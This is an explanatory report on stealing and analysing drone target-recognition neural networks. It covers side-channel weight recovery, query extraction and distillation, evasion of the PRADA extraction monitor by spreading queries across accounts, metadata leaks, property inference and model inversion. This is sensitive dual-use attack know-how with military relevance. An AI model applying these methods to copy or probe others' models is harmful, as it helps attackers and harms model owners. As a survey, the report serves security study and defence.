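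Rounding makes some weights hard to recover. In the 16-bit format that many networks use, the next number after 8 is about 8.008. If the running total is 8 and the processor adds 0.001 or 0.003, the result is still 8, so an attacker can't use the emissions to tell apart the two weights responsible. Weights in deeper layers are also hard to recover, because trained networks discard irrelevant detail at each stage and many of the values that reach those layers are zero. A weight that the processor keeps multiplying by zero doesn't change the total.

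Approximate weights are much easier to extract, because small errors tend to disappear in the same rounding. Without noise, the team needed more than 150,000 simulated measurements to copy a simple network exactly, but only 5,000 for a copy that classified images as accurately as the original. An 11-layer network with 9.7 million weights took 20,000 measurements. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough, and the computing had already cost more than $5,000. Even a partial copy was useful, because an attacker with the early layers needed less training data to rebuild the rest.

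Noise prevents this for now. On the team's scale, the attack on the simple network failed at a noise level of 16, even with 800,000 measurements, and the team estimated the real Jetson's noise level at 850.

The simulations used floating-point numbers, but many drones run 8-bit integer models. Adding integers does not round small products away, so those models may be easier to copy, as the team acknowledges. Nobody seems to have tested this on a complete network. The published evidence supports only the claim that the first layer of an encrypted 8-bit recogniser on a Jetson can be read out in a laboratory.

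Some models would take an attacker less work to extract. Horvath and colleagues' *Kraken* study points out that some developers adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged, so only the additions are secret. This shortcut would not work on the example recogniser, because its makers adjusted all 25 million weights.

### Crash damage

Reading a file requires only the storage chip, which can survive a crash that destroys the rest of the drone. Working memory normally loses its contents soon after the power goes, so an analyst has to get the computer running again to read it. Measuring emissions is harder still, because the processor has to run the model thousands or millions of times. In the university's release on the Edge TPU attack, Kurian listed access to the device "while it is running an AI model" among the attack's conditions.

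Encryption makes it harder for a captor to recover weights from a damaged drone. If each drone has a different key stored inside its processor, the captor can't decrypt the storage chip once the processor is shattered, even if the chip is intact. If all the drones share a key, or have none, the captor may be able to combine working parts from several wrecks.

There seem to be no public figures on how often a drone's storage survives, but an owner whose files are unencrypted should not count on crashes to destroy them. If each wreck has a probability *s* of containing a readable chip, the chance of finding at least one among *n* wrecks is

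1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

Even if only one wreck in 100 had a readable chip, 300 wrecks would give the enemy a 95 percent chance of getting the file. A damaged file might also be useful, because the simulations of partial copying suggest that someone who recovered only the early layers could retrain the missing ones. No one appears to have tried this with a file from a crashed drone.

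## Can a model be copied when only its answers can be observed?

Someone who can't read a model's weights may still be able to run it. A drone's computer might keep the model encrypted inside a protected chip but still accept camera frames and output each object's name and position. A foreign customer of a recognition service that runs on the seller's computers has similar access. An attacker with this black-box access can try to rebuild the model from its answers, which is called query extraction. The published experiments used civilian models, and researchers have made near-exact copies only of tiny neural networks.

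### Accuracy and fidelity

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a copy's accuracy, which is how often it is right, from its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original. If the thermal recogniser from the earlier example mistakes a lorry with a hot exhaust for a tank, an accurate copy would call it a lorry, while a faithful copy would call it a tank.

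An enemy who wants a recogniser for its own drones needs accuracy, but one who wants to fool the original needs fidelity, because the attack exploits the original's mistakes. Fidelity also helps with membership inference, which depends on how confident the original was about particular records.

The strictest goal is a copy that gives the same output as the original on every possible input. Even such a copy would not reveal the original's exact weights, because in many networks, doubling all the weights leading into a neuron (one of the small units that make up a layer) and halving those leading out of it changes no output.

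### Solving for the weights

A very simple model shows how answers can give away weights. It takes two measurements of an object, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and outputs the probability *p* that the object is a tank. The log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), follow a linear formula:

log-odds = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

The attacker knows the form of the equation but not *w*₁, *w*₂ or *b*, and makes three queries:

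| Query (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.62 | 0.5 | *b* = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.92 | 2.5 | *w*₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.38 | −0.5 | *w*₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The attacker can now predict the model's answer to any input. At (3, 4), for instance, the log-odds must be 6 − 4 + 0.5 = 2.5.

Copying a model of this kind with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 queries. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tried the method on models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's machine-learning service (*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, 2016). They copied a digit recogniser in 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. When a model returned only class names, without probabilities, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

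Many neural networks compute functions made of linear pieces. After each layer computes its weighted sums, the network replaces the negative ones with zero, an operation called ReLU. As the input moves in one direction, the output changes at a constant rate until some neuron's sum crosses zero, where the rate changes abruptly. A network with a single neuron might compute 3 × max(0, 2*x* − 4). Its output is 0 up to *x* = 2 and then rises by 6 for every unit of *x*, so an attacker who sweeps through values of *x* will find a kink at 2.

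When a network has many inputs, the attacker finds a kink and measures how sharply the output bends there as each input changes in turn. These measurements are proportional to the weights of the neuron that caused the kink. The attacker needs a further step to find the weights' overall sign, because the bend looks the same whichever side of the kink the neuron is active on. After recovering the whole first layer, the attacker can compute its outputs and repeat the process on the second.

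Jagielski and colleagues showed how to copy a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) from its answers alone. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the method to deeper networks in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). Their largest example was a digit recogniser with one hidden layer and 100,000 weights, which they copied almost perfectly in under an hour, using about 3 million queries.

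### How far exact copying had got by late 2026

Networks with many layers were hard to copy for years, partly because small errors in one layer spoil the measurements of the next. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, report that earlier methods failed in practice beyond the third hidden layer. Their attack copied a network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, using about 930 million queries over 19.5 hours. The copy had all the weights it needed on about 73 percent of the input space. When they doubled the width to 16 neurons per layer, the attack stalled at the seventh layer.

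Image recognisers usually have convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across the whole picture, and pooling layers. Pooling layers often keep only the largest value in each patch, which hides many of the kinks. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) overcame this by also using the points where two values in a patch tie for largest. The attack recovered all the weights of a cut-down LeNet-5, a classic network for reading handwritten digits, with about 210 million queries.

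These attacks assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed that assumption for small convolutional networks in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. Each recovered set of weights is zero outside the image patch that feeds into a neuron, so the positions of the nonzero weights reveal the size and spacing of the patches. Extracting one small network took about 1.5 million queries in total, and finding the architecture needed no queries beyond those used to recover the weights.

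Attacks that use only the class name look for bends in the boundaries where the answer switches from one class to another. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that a single neuron that is almost always active can block such an attack, and that catching the neuron inactive becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo nevertheless copied trained networks with four and six hidden layers from class names alone, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98 percent of inputs, though those inputs were random noise rather than pictures.

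The last column of this table gives the calculated time for the same number of queries on a device that processes 30 frames a second.

| Work | Network copied | Output the attacker sees | Queries | Time at 30 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 1 hidden layer, 100,000 weights | Exact score | 3 million | 27 hours |
| Chen and colleagues | Cut-down LeNet-5, about 11,000 weights | Exact scores | 210 million | 81 days |
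| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | 8 hidden layers, about 25,000 weights | Exact scores | 930 million | 1 year |
| Ito and colleagues | 4 hidden layers, about 13,500 weights | Class name | 5.3 billion | 5.6 years |
| Ito and colleagues | 6 hidden layers, about 14,000 weights | Class name | 106 billion | 110 years |

The example recogniser has 25 million weights, about 1,000 times as many as any of the deep networks in the table. The attacks also need conditions that would rarely hold on a drone. The attacker must be able to feed in any numbers, including ones no camera would produce, and the network must calculate very precisely, typically with 64-bit numbers. A drone's 8-bit model rounds so coarsely that its output moves in small steps, which would be hard to tell apart from kinks. No published method comes close to recovering the weights of a realistic target recogniser from its answers,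 although the methods have improved quickly since 2025.

### Training a copy on the answers

Distillation is a much cheaper way to copy a model, and it doesn't involve solving for weights. The attacker collects images, runs them through the original, records its answers and trains a new model to give the same ones. The new model can have a different architecture. If the original gives class *k* the probability *q*ₖ and the copy gives it *p*ₖ, the loss for one image is

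L = −Σ *q*ₖ log *p*ₖ

When the original returns only a class name, this reduces to the ordinary training loss, −log *p*. Full probabilities are more informative, because an answer of 70 percent tank, 25 percent armoured personnel carrier and 5 percent lorry also shows which vehicles the original treats as similar.

Jagielski and colleagues copied a model that sorted small colour photographs into ten classes with 95.75 percent accuracy. A copy trained on the model's answers to 4,000 images was 93.29 percent accurate, and one trained on 250 answers was 87.98 percent accurate. Both copies also learned from the rest of the original's 50,000 training images, without labels. A copy that had only the 250 answered images to learn from was about 53 percent accurate. An enemy would not have the secret training images, but could photograph plenty of similar vehicles. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction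 Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can also reconstruct the object detectors of self-driving cars through black-box access.

The original's answers add less when the attacker already knows what is in the pictures. In a larger test, Jagielski and colleagues queried a model trained on a billion Instagram images, using 1.3 million public photographs. Their copy had the right label among its top five guesses 94.3 percent of the time. A model trained on the photographs' existing public labels reached 93.7 percent without any queries. An army that wants to recognise its own tanks can likewise label its own pictures. Those labels wouldn't reveal the original's mistakes, so the army would probably want fidelity from the queries.

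Distillation is weaker on fidelity, meaning how often the copy agrees with the original. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a clothing recogniser on the same labelled images and found that they agreed with the original on about 93.4 percent of ordinary test pictures. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the images raised this only to 93.7 percent, because graphics processors introduce small random differences. On pictures altered to fool the original, agreement fell to 67 percent, which makes the copy less useful for designing camouflage. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) also points out that high agreement on ordinary pictures doesn't mean that the weights match.

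An attacker who still has the device can work around some of this by using the copy to sort through thousands of possible disguises on an ordinary computer, then testing the most promising ones on the original.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

The best-known large-scale case dates from September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "industrial-scale" distillation of American chatbot models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies allege that the companies have taken billions of tokens (short pieces of text) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique,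 but they object that the companies broke the American firms' terms of use and hid what they were doing, for example by going through resellers and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

The agencies say that companies distilling on this scale develop their models much faster and spend less on training. The agencies are also the accusers, but if they are right, distillation can transfer valuable abilities even when the original's owner is watching for it. Chatbots are only loosely comparable to target recognisers, because a chatbot may return pages of reasoning in answer to one question, while a recogniser with 12 classes may return a single name. Each answer from a recogniser therefore provides far less information for training a copy.

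### Monitoring queries over a network

The owner of a model that runs on a server can limit how many queries each user makes, return less precise probabilities, or look for suspicious patterns in the queries. A monitor called PRADA checks whether the differences between a user's successive queries follow the bell-shaped distribution typical of normal use.

Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, tested the PRADA monitor with military networks in mind, where a well-resourced attacker could control many accounts. They sent 2,500 attack queries to a small digit recogniser in four ways, and measured the share of attack queries PRADA caught and the share of its alarms that were correct.

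| How the attacker sent the queries | Attack queries caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| From one account | 46.2% | 100% |
| Spread over 400 accounts | 0% | – |
| Spread over 400 accounts, with the monitor pooling all of them | 83.1% | 100% |
| The same, hidden in traffic that was 99% harmless | 99.3% | 1.0% |

The second attack succeeded because each account sent only six or seven queries, and PRADA does not start its test until it has seen 50 from one account. Pooling queries across accounts closed that gap. In the last test, the monitor still caught nearly all the attack queries, but only because it flagged almost every query. If one query in 100 is hostile, a monitor that flags every query will be right in 1 percent of its alarms.

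Hiding the attack this way takes about 250,000 queries, since the 2,500 hostile ones make up only 1 percent of traffic. The experiment covered only one monitor and one very simple model, so a better monitor might do well. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest examining what an attacker could learn from the queries, rather than the queries' statistical pattern.

### When the attacker owns the device

None of these defences works well on a captured drone. The owner can't see the queries, has no account to close and can't send the device new instructions. A monitor could run on the drone, but the captor could switch off the power whenever the monitor raised an alarm, or move to another captured drone.

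A fixed limit on queries, if low enough to prevent distillation, would also stop the drone from working soon after take-off, because at 30 frames a second a recogniser answers 4,000 queries in a little over two minutes. The attacker needs varied images rather than 4,000 views of the same field, and might feed in stored pictures through the camera's connector or, if the device accepts only its own camera, show them on a screen. Thermal cameras make this harder because an ordinary screen doesn't reproduce a vehicle's heat.

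A seller could configure exported devices to log the queries they receive, then check the logs during maintenance. That might expose a careless customer, but only after the customer had copied the model.

The designer can still choose how much the device outputs. Returning fewer probabilities may not help much. When Jagielski and colleagues limited the Instagram-trained model's output to its five most likely classes, their copies were about as accurate as before. Returning only a class name removes more information. Tramèr and colleagues found that this made simpler models take up to 100 times as many queries to copy. If distillation needed 100 times as many, 4,000 queries would become 400,000, which a drone's computer can answer in less than four hours.

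## What do the recovered files and weights reveal about sensors and targets?

An analyst who has copied a drone's storage can learn some facts just by opening the files, as Ukrainian specialists did with the Molniya. Other facts require running the model on chosen pictures. Learning about the training set as a whole takes far more work, because the analyst has to train many other models for comparison.

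### What the settings give away

Conversion software often writes a description of a model into the model file. The V2U may run YOLOv5, which was made by Ultralytics, and the company's published code for its newer models writes such a description. It includes the class names, the size of the input image, the number of colour or infrared channels, and the time of conversion with the computer's offset from universal time. An offset of +03:00 would fit Moscow, or Kyiv in summer.

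The description can also include the words "trained on" and the location of the dataset's settings file. In a sample that Ultralytics provides with its software for running models, that location is a full folder path on the developer's computer. A carelessly named folder could reveal a project or a supplier.

Compiling the model does not necessarily remove these details. According to Ultralytics' *NVIDIA TensorRT Export for YOLO26 Models*, the compiled format that runs on Jetsons begins with a readable header containing the class names and image size. The converter also leaves in the same folder an intermediate copy in ONNX, a standard format that is much easier to work with. Engineers who convert the model on the drone's own computer, one of the options Ultralytics suggests, have to remember to delete that copy.

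Developers can remove the description before a drone flies, and older or customised software may record less. If the details remain, an analyst might interpret them as follows.

| Item | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Class names | Objects the owner wanted the model to tell apart | "Civilian car" may be there so that the drone avoids cars |
| Number of outputs | Size of the target library | Some classes may be left over from the base model |
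| Input size | Usually the image size used in training | The software may shrink each frame or cut it into tiles first |
| Number of channels | One for a thermal or black-and-white camera, three for colour, more for a multispectral one | Engineers often copy a thermal image into three channels to suit a base model trained on colour photographs |
| Normalisation constants | Average brightness or temperature of the training images | Engineers may have kept the base model's constants |
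| Map tiles | Where the drone could navigate, and the season when the pictures were taken | One set of tiles may serve many missions |

Deleting the class names from a model doesn't hide how many classes it has. Ultralytics' *ONNX Export for YOLO26 Models* describes the usual format, in which a model with 80 classes returns 84 numbers for each of 8,400 candidate positions: four for the box around the object and one score for each class. A model with 12 classes would return 16. Some versions return only the final detections, but an analyst with the weights can still count the outputs of the last layer.

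Normalisation constants are less familiar. Before a frame enters the model, the software may shift and scale each pixel value *x*:

*x*′ = (*x* − μ) / σ

Engineers often set μ and σ to the average and spread of pixel values in the training images. If a thermal camera reports temperature and μ corresponds to −5 °C, the training images probably came mostly from winter. If μ and σ match a well-known public dataset, they identify the likely base model and little else. *Adding metadata to ONNX model* explains how to store these constants, along with the class names and image resolution, for use with Deepness, a tool that runs models on aerial images inside mapping software. Its example uses a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, which leave the pixel values unchanged and give no information about the training images.

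Analysts may be able to learn much about the sensor from the camera itself. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that the V2U contained a Sony image sensor, and analysts can usually find a public data sheet using a sensor's type number. The settings in the recovered files are more useful when the camera is destroyed or when the model was trained on images from a different camera.

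### Estimating the recognition range

Camera details and model settings together allow a rough estimate of how far away a drone can recognise a vehicle. If the vehicle is *L* metres long and *R* metres away, the lens has focal length *f* and each pixel on the sensor is *p* wide, the vehicle's image covers about

*n* = *Lf* / (*pR*) pixels

Suppose the example recogniser's thermal camera has a 25-millimetre lens and 12-micrometre pixels. At a range of *R* metres, a vehicle 7 metres long spans 7 × 0.025 / (0.000012 × *R*), or about 14,583/*R*, pixels. At 500 metres that is about 29 pixels. If the smallest vehicles in the training images were 20 pixels long, the model should recognise this one out to about 730 metres.

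The 20-pixel limit may appear in leftover training settings. If it doesn't, the analyst can shrink pictures of a vehicle until the model stops recognising it. This test is a better guide than the settings, because a model may work somewhat below its smallest training size or fail well above it.

The estimate assumes that the drone sees the vehicle side-on and that the model receives the frame at full resolution. It also assumes clear air, a sharp lens and a vehicle noticeably warmer or colder than the ground. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each one matters.

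| Change to the example | Estimated range |
|---|---|
| None | 730 m |
| The drone sees the vehicle end-on, 3.5 m wide | 365 m |
| The software halves the frame's width and height | 365 m |
| The lens is 50 mm | 1,460 m |
| The model needs only 10 pixels | 1,460 m |

Fielded systems recognise targets at similar distances. CSIS reports that recognition distances in Ukraine grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. With the example's sensor and 20-pixel limit, recognising a target at 1 kilometre would require a lens with a focal length of about 34 millimetres.

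A defender could use even a rough figure, for example to check whether a jammer's range exceeds the drone's lock-on distance.

### Testing the model on known vehicles

An army can run photographs of its own vehicles through an enemy's recogniser to learn how it classifies them. The army could photograph a tank with a camera similar to the enemy's from 36 directions, at three heights and five distances, both bare and under each of three kinds of camouflage, for a total of 2,160 pictures. A computer that processes 30 pictures a second would finish in 72 seconds, so nearly all the work is in taking the pictures.

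The analyst records the class and confidence the model gives each picture. The results might show that the model recognises the tank reliably from the side but often classifies it as a lorry from behind, or that a particular net prevents recognition only beyond 400 metres. The army can test its decoys in the same way. According to CSIS, both sides in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and false artillery. Tests on a captured recogniser would show which decoys it classifies as real equipment.

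The analyst can run this test without the training records because it measures how the model behaves now. The owner trained the model to recognise vehicles that weren't in its training images, so new pictures of the same type of tank should work about as well as the secret ones.

It is harder to work out what the owner knew. The example recogniser's 12 probabilities must add up to one, so when it is shown a combine harvester, it still divides them among 12 military vehicles. An analyst who saw "tank, 70 percent" might wrongly conclude that harvesters were in the target library. The analyst should therefore also test plenty of objects that nobody would target and check what scores they get. Detectors such as YOLO score each class separately and can give every class a low score, which makes their scores easier to interpret.

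Suppose an army has a new armoured vehicle that it has never shown in public, and the captured model classifies it as an armoured vehicle. The model may have learned from similar vehicles. If it has a separate class for the new type and consistently distinguishes it from lookalikes, the enemy probably has pictures or detailed models of the vehicle, and the army would want to find out how the enemy got them.

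An analyst who has the weights can also calculate how much each pixel affects the score for "tank". The result, a saliency map, may show that the model relies on the hot engine deck or the gun barrel. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations such as saliency maps in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026), and point out that attackers can sometimes derive the explanations themselves from a model's answers. An analyst without the weights could, for example, cover one part of the picture at a time and see how the score changes. Knowing which features matter makes it easier to design camouflage or alterations that fool the model.

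No public report describes either side in Ukraine testing a captured recogniser in this way. The test requires only a working copy and some vehicles, though, so a military laboratory would probably try it first.

### Property inference

Property inference works by comparing the captured model with models whose training data the analyst controls. To test whether 50 percent or 20 percent of the example's images came from night flights, the analyst would:

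1. collect similar images and assemble many training sets, half of them with 50 percent night images and half with 20 percent;
2. train a model on each set;
3. train a second classifier to tell the two groups of models apart, using their weights or their answers to a fixed set of pictures;
4. run that classifier on the captured model.

*Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) describes the problem as a game. A trainer secretly picks one of two kinds of training data at random and trains a model on a sample of it. The attacker sees the model and guesses which kind was used. An attack has to do better than random guessing, which is right half the time.

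Comparing two models' weights directly is awkward because the models can behave identically even when the neurons within each layer are in a different order. The leading weight-based method therefore summarises each layer in a way that ignores the order.

Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, developed a method that uses only the models' answers. It measures how far the probabilities *N* from one of the analyst's own models are from the captured model's probabilities *M*, adding over the classes *c*:

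D(*N* ‖ *M*) = Σ *N*(*c*) log [*N*(*c*) / *M*(*c*)]

Suppose the captured model gives one picture a 70 percent probability of being a tank and 30 percent of being a lorry. A model trained on many night images gives 80 and 20 percent, and one trained on few gives 50 and 50. The captured model's output is about 0.03 from the first model's and 0.09 from the second's, so it is closer to the first on this picture. The attack averages over many pictures and adds up the comparisons between every pair of models from the two groups.

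Suri and colleagues tested both approaches on models whose training data had either a 50 or a 20 percent share of some property. These are the results for five of their twelve combinations of task and property.

| What the model was trained to do | Property of the training set | Correct guesses from answers | Correct guesses from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge age group from hand X-rays | Share of females | 99.9% | 99.4% |
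| Judge sex from hand X-rays | Share in the younger age group | 99.9% | 66.0% |
| Detect smiles in face photographs | Share of women | 89.6% | 57.6% |
| Detect open mouths | Share with high cheekbones | 84.6% | 95.8% |
| Detect open mouths | Share with wavy hair | 56.8% | 92.0% |

Neither approach was always better. Someone with the weights can use both, because they can also query the copied model. They can first test both on models they build themselves to see which suits the question.

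High accuracy here can still mean a modest leak, because telling 50 percent from 20 percent doesn't take much information. Suri and colleagues convert each result into the number of examples from the training distribution that would reveal as much. By their measure, the smile detector leaked about as much as two examples would, and the X-ray models about as much as 20.

The experiments also favored the attacker, whose data and the owner's came from separate parts of the same public dataset. An analyst studying a secret thermal collection would have to use other images, and differences in cameras, terrain and weather could easily outweigh the difference between 50 and 20 percent night flights. In the main tests, the attacker also knew the model's architecture. When Suri and colleagues withheld the architecture, or gave the two sides different pre-trained components, results varied widely.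 Some attacks still worked when the model returned only class names.

The analyst also has to choose the right property to test for. A test that distinguishes a training set with 50 percent night images from one with 20 percent can't show what share of the images was taken over snow, even if that share matters more. If the analyst initially sees a 10 percent chance that the set was mostly winter images, a positive result from a test that is right 90 percent of the time raises that chance only to 50 percent.

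Network size is another limit. The face models had five convolutional layers followed by three simpler ones, which made them far smaller than a modern detector. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cites an argument that training a classifier on other models' weights does not work well for deep networks because of their complexity. Suri and Evans extended the weight-based method to convolutional networks, and the newer method avoids the problem by using the model's answers instead of its weights. However, nobody seems to have published a convincing test on a full-size target recogniser.

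*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* also objects that general facts about a dataset rarely disclose anything about an individual. That is a good reason for a hospital to worry less, but a military owner may care more about the general facts, because a high share of images from one border region could expose where its drones have been flying.

A variant of the attack tests only whether something appeared in the training data. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) treats this as the special case in which one of the two shares is zero. An analyst could use it to check whether the owner had any images of a new missile launcher. If the launcher has its own class, the analyst could find this out with much less effort from the class list or a few test pictures.

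An analyst might also compare the model's accuracy on day and night pictures, and take poor results at night as a sign that it was trained on few night images. Suri and Evans proposed attacks based on accuracy. In the later tests, the best of these was right at least 90 percent of the time on the X-ray models but did little better than guessing on the face models.

### Radar and infrared models

None of those twelve tests used radar or thermal images. The X-rays are the nearest equivalent, but only because they are also made outside visible light.

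Most published work on radar target recognition uses MSTAR, a set of radar images that the US military collected in the 1990s and later partly released. Its standard version covers ten types of vehicle, mostly of Soviet design, imaged from all directions. Many networks classify these vehicles correctly more than 99 percent of the time. Because the images are public, researchers have had little reason to study what a model trained on them reveals, and have focused on accuracy and ways to fool the models.

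A known weakness of MSTAR is that networks can often identify a vehicle from the ground around it, because the collectors imaged each type at only a few places. A radar recogniser trained on the set can therefore learn something about the collection sites as well as the vehicles. This does not show that an analyst could extract that information without already having the images.

Settings may reveal more about a radar than about a camera. To separate two points a distance *d* apart along its line of sight, a radar needs a bandwidth *B* of about

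*B* = *c* / (2*d*)

where *c* is the speed of light. If the preprocessing settings specify a resolution of 0.3 metres, the radar must use about 500 megahertz of bandwidth. The owner may consider that figure secret even if the whole target library is familiar. An analyst has to make sure that the setting is the true resolution, since software often stores radar images with pixels smaller than the detail the radar can separate.

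There is also very little public evidence about the confidentiality of thermal recognisers. The attacks should work on them in principle, because the networks are similar and only the images differ, but how much they would recover is unknown. Thermal images vary with the weather, the time of day and how long an engine has been running. This variation could leave clear traces of when the owner collected the images, or it could blur the differences an analyst is looking for.

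### Threat libraries in electronic warfare

Militaries already protect another kind of target library, the list of known radars stored in an aircraft's radar warning receiver. The receiver measures incoming radar pulses and compares them with this list. An entry may give a radar's frequencies, pulse length, the interval between pulses and how its beam scans the sky. The F-35 fighter carries such information in mission data files, which specialists prepare for particular regions.

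A readable mission data file would be much more revealing than a neural network of the same size. An enemy could look up its own radars and see exactly which signals the aircraft expects from them. It could also see which of its radars were missing, and switch to a mode the file did not include. If the file described a mode the enemy had used only in secret tests, the enemy would know that someone had intercepted the test signals.

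Answering most of the same questions about a neural network requires experiments. A missing entry is also harder to spot, because the model may recognise an unlisted vehicle as something similar. Weights therefore offer some protection, but a captor who owns the vehicles in question can overcome much of it with a few days of testing.

Cheap drones may now carry both kinds of library. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine published information on parts from a passive radar seeker that Russia has begun fitting to Geran-2 drones so they can find and attack Ukrainian air-defence radars. Such a seeker needs some way to tell which signals to follow. If it uses a stored list of frequencies and pulse patterns, Ukrainian specialists who can read the list would learn which of their radars Russia has measured and could change how those radars transmit.

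## Can training images be reconstructed from a model?

An analyst with a copied recogniser may try to recover the secret images it learned from in two main ways. Model inversion searches for an image that the model confidently assigns to a class. Reconstruction from weights looks for a set of images that would have produced exactly those weights in training. Researchers have produced recognisable faces with inversion, and near-copies of training images from the weights of very small networks.

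### Searching for an image the model accepts

Model inversion resembles training with the roles swapped, because the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The analyst looks for the image *x* that maximises

log *p*(*c* | *x*) − λR(*x*)

Here *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to class *c*, R(*x*) is a penalty for unrealistic images and λ sets the penalty's weight. For example, R might add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. A program starts from a blank image and repeatedly shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that raises this total. Without a penalty, the search usually produces an image that looks like noise to a person, even when *p*(*c* | *x*) is high.

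Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used such a search to recover faces. They trained three models on black-and-white photographs of 40 people, seven per person. The attack needed only a person's name and the model, and it took 1.4 seconds on the simplest model, which had no hidden layers. Crowd workers then tried to pick the person out of five photographs, or to say that the person was absent. With images recovered from the simplest model, they were right about 75 percent of the time. Images from a network with one hidden layer showed only a faint outline of the features, and those from a network with two were blurrier still.

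An attacker who could only query the two more complex models would have needed 50 to 80 days to reconstruct each face. In black-box tests on the simplest model, rounding its probabilities to the nearest 0.05 made the reconstructed faces unrecognisable. An analyst who has copied the weights faces neither obstacle.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, pointed out that faces are a favourable case for reconstruction because each class in a face recogniser is one person, so an average of the class still looks like that person. When they inverted a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, such as aeroplanes and dogs, the results showed no recognisable object.

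### Which results would disclose a signature

Papers often call any of these results a reconstruction, but they would disclose different things about a military dataset.

| Result | What it would show in the thermal example | Would it disclose a classified signature? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical image of a class | A generic heat picture of one type of tank | Yes, if the hot and cold areas are in the right places |
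| Close likeness of one object | The heat pattern of a particular vehicle, such as the only prototype | Yes, at least for that vehicle |
| Near-copy of a training image | A secret picture, with its background and viewpoint | Yes, and perhaps also where and how someone took it |

A signature belongs to a type of vehicle, so an enemy could learn it from an accurate typical image without a copy of any secret photograph. However, the search only looks for an image that the model scores highly as the target vehicle. If the recogniser distinguishes a tank from the other 11 vehicles by a hot exhaust at the left rear, the resulting image will probably show the exhaust but may get the rest of the tank wrong.

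The disclosure also matters only if the enemy didn't already know the signature. Most classes in a target library are probably the enemy's own vehicles, which it can photograph whenever it likes. The sensitive classes would be the owner's vehicles, included so that the drone avoids them, and equipment from other countries.

### Adding an image generator

Inversion worked poorly on deep networks until researchers added a second model. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *The Secret Revealer*, introduced an attack that uses an image generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers *z* into a picture G(*z*). The attacker trains the generator on other images, such as public photographs of faces, and then searches for the *z* that maximises

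log *p*(*c* | G(*z*)) − λR(*z*)

If *z* has 512 numbers, the search adjusts 512 values instead of the 327,680 pixels in one of the example's thermal images. The search is also unlikely to produce noise, because a generator trained to produce faces outputs a face for almost any *z*.

Using a generator makes the results harder to interpret, because it supplies skin, hair and lighting whether or not the model under attack has learned anything about them. A sharp, lifelike picture therefore shows that the generator is good, and only the features that the search had to adjust are evidence about the secret training data.

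In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) deleted about 98 percent of the pixels in every training photograph before training a face recogniser. A generator-based attack still produced complete faces, and a separate classifier matched 59 percent of them to the right person, compared with 63 percent for a similarly accurate model trained on whole photographs. Most of each reconstructed face cannot have been a copy, because the model was trained without those pixels. It had presumably learned what distinguished each person from the few pixels that remained.

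They also trained a network on photographs with randomly shuffled names, so that it could only learn the answers by memorising them. It memorised 99.6 percent, yet inversion failed. A failed inversion is therefore poor evidence that the weights contain no information about individual images.

### How often does inversion really succeed?

Researchers usually count an inversion attack as a success if a second classifier, trained on the same private images, identifies the intended person in the reconstructed pictures. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, argue that this test greatly overstates how much private data leaks, because a picture that fools one classifier often fools another that learned the same task. They rescored 27 combinations of attack, model and dataset, using Gemini 2.0, a general AI model that can compare images, to check whether each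 picture matched real photographs of the target.

These are four of their results.

| Private images | Images the generator learned from | Success according to the classifier | Success according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors' faces | Ordinary photographs of faces | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| Actors' faces, with a different attack | Faces in works of art | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| Celebrities' faces | Photographs from the same collection | 98.73% | 73.73% |
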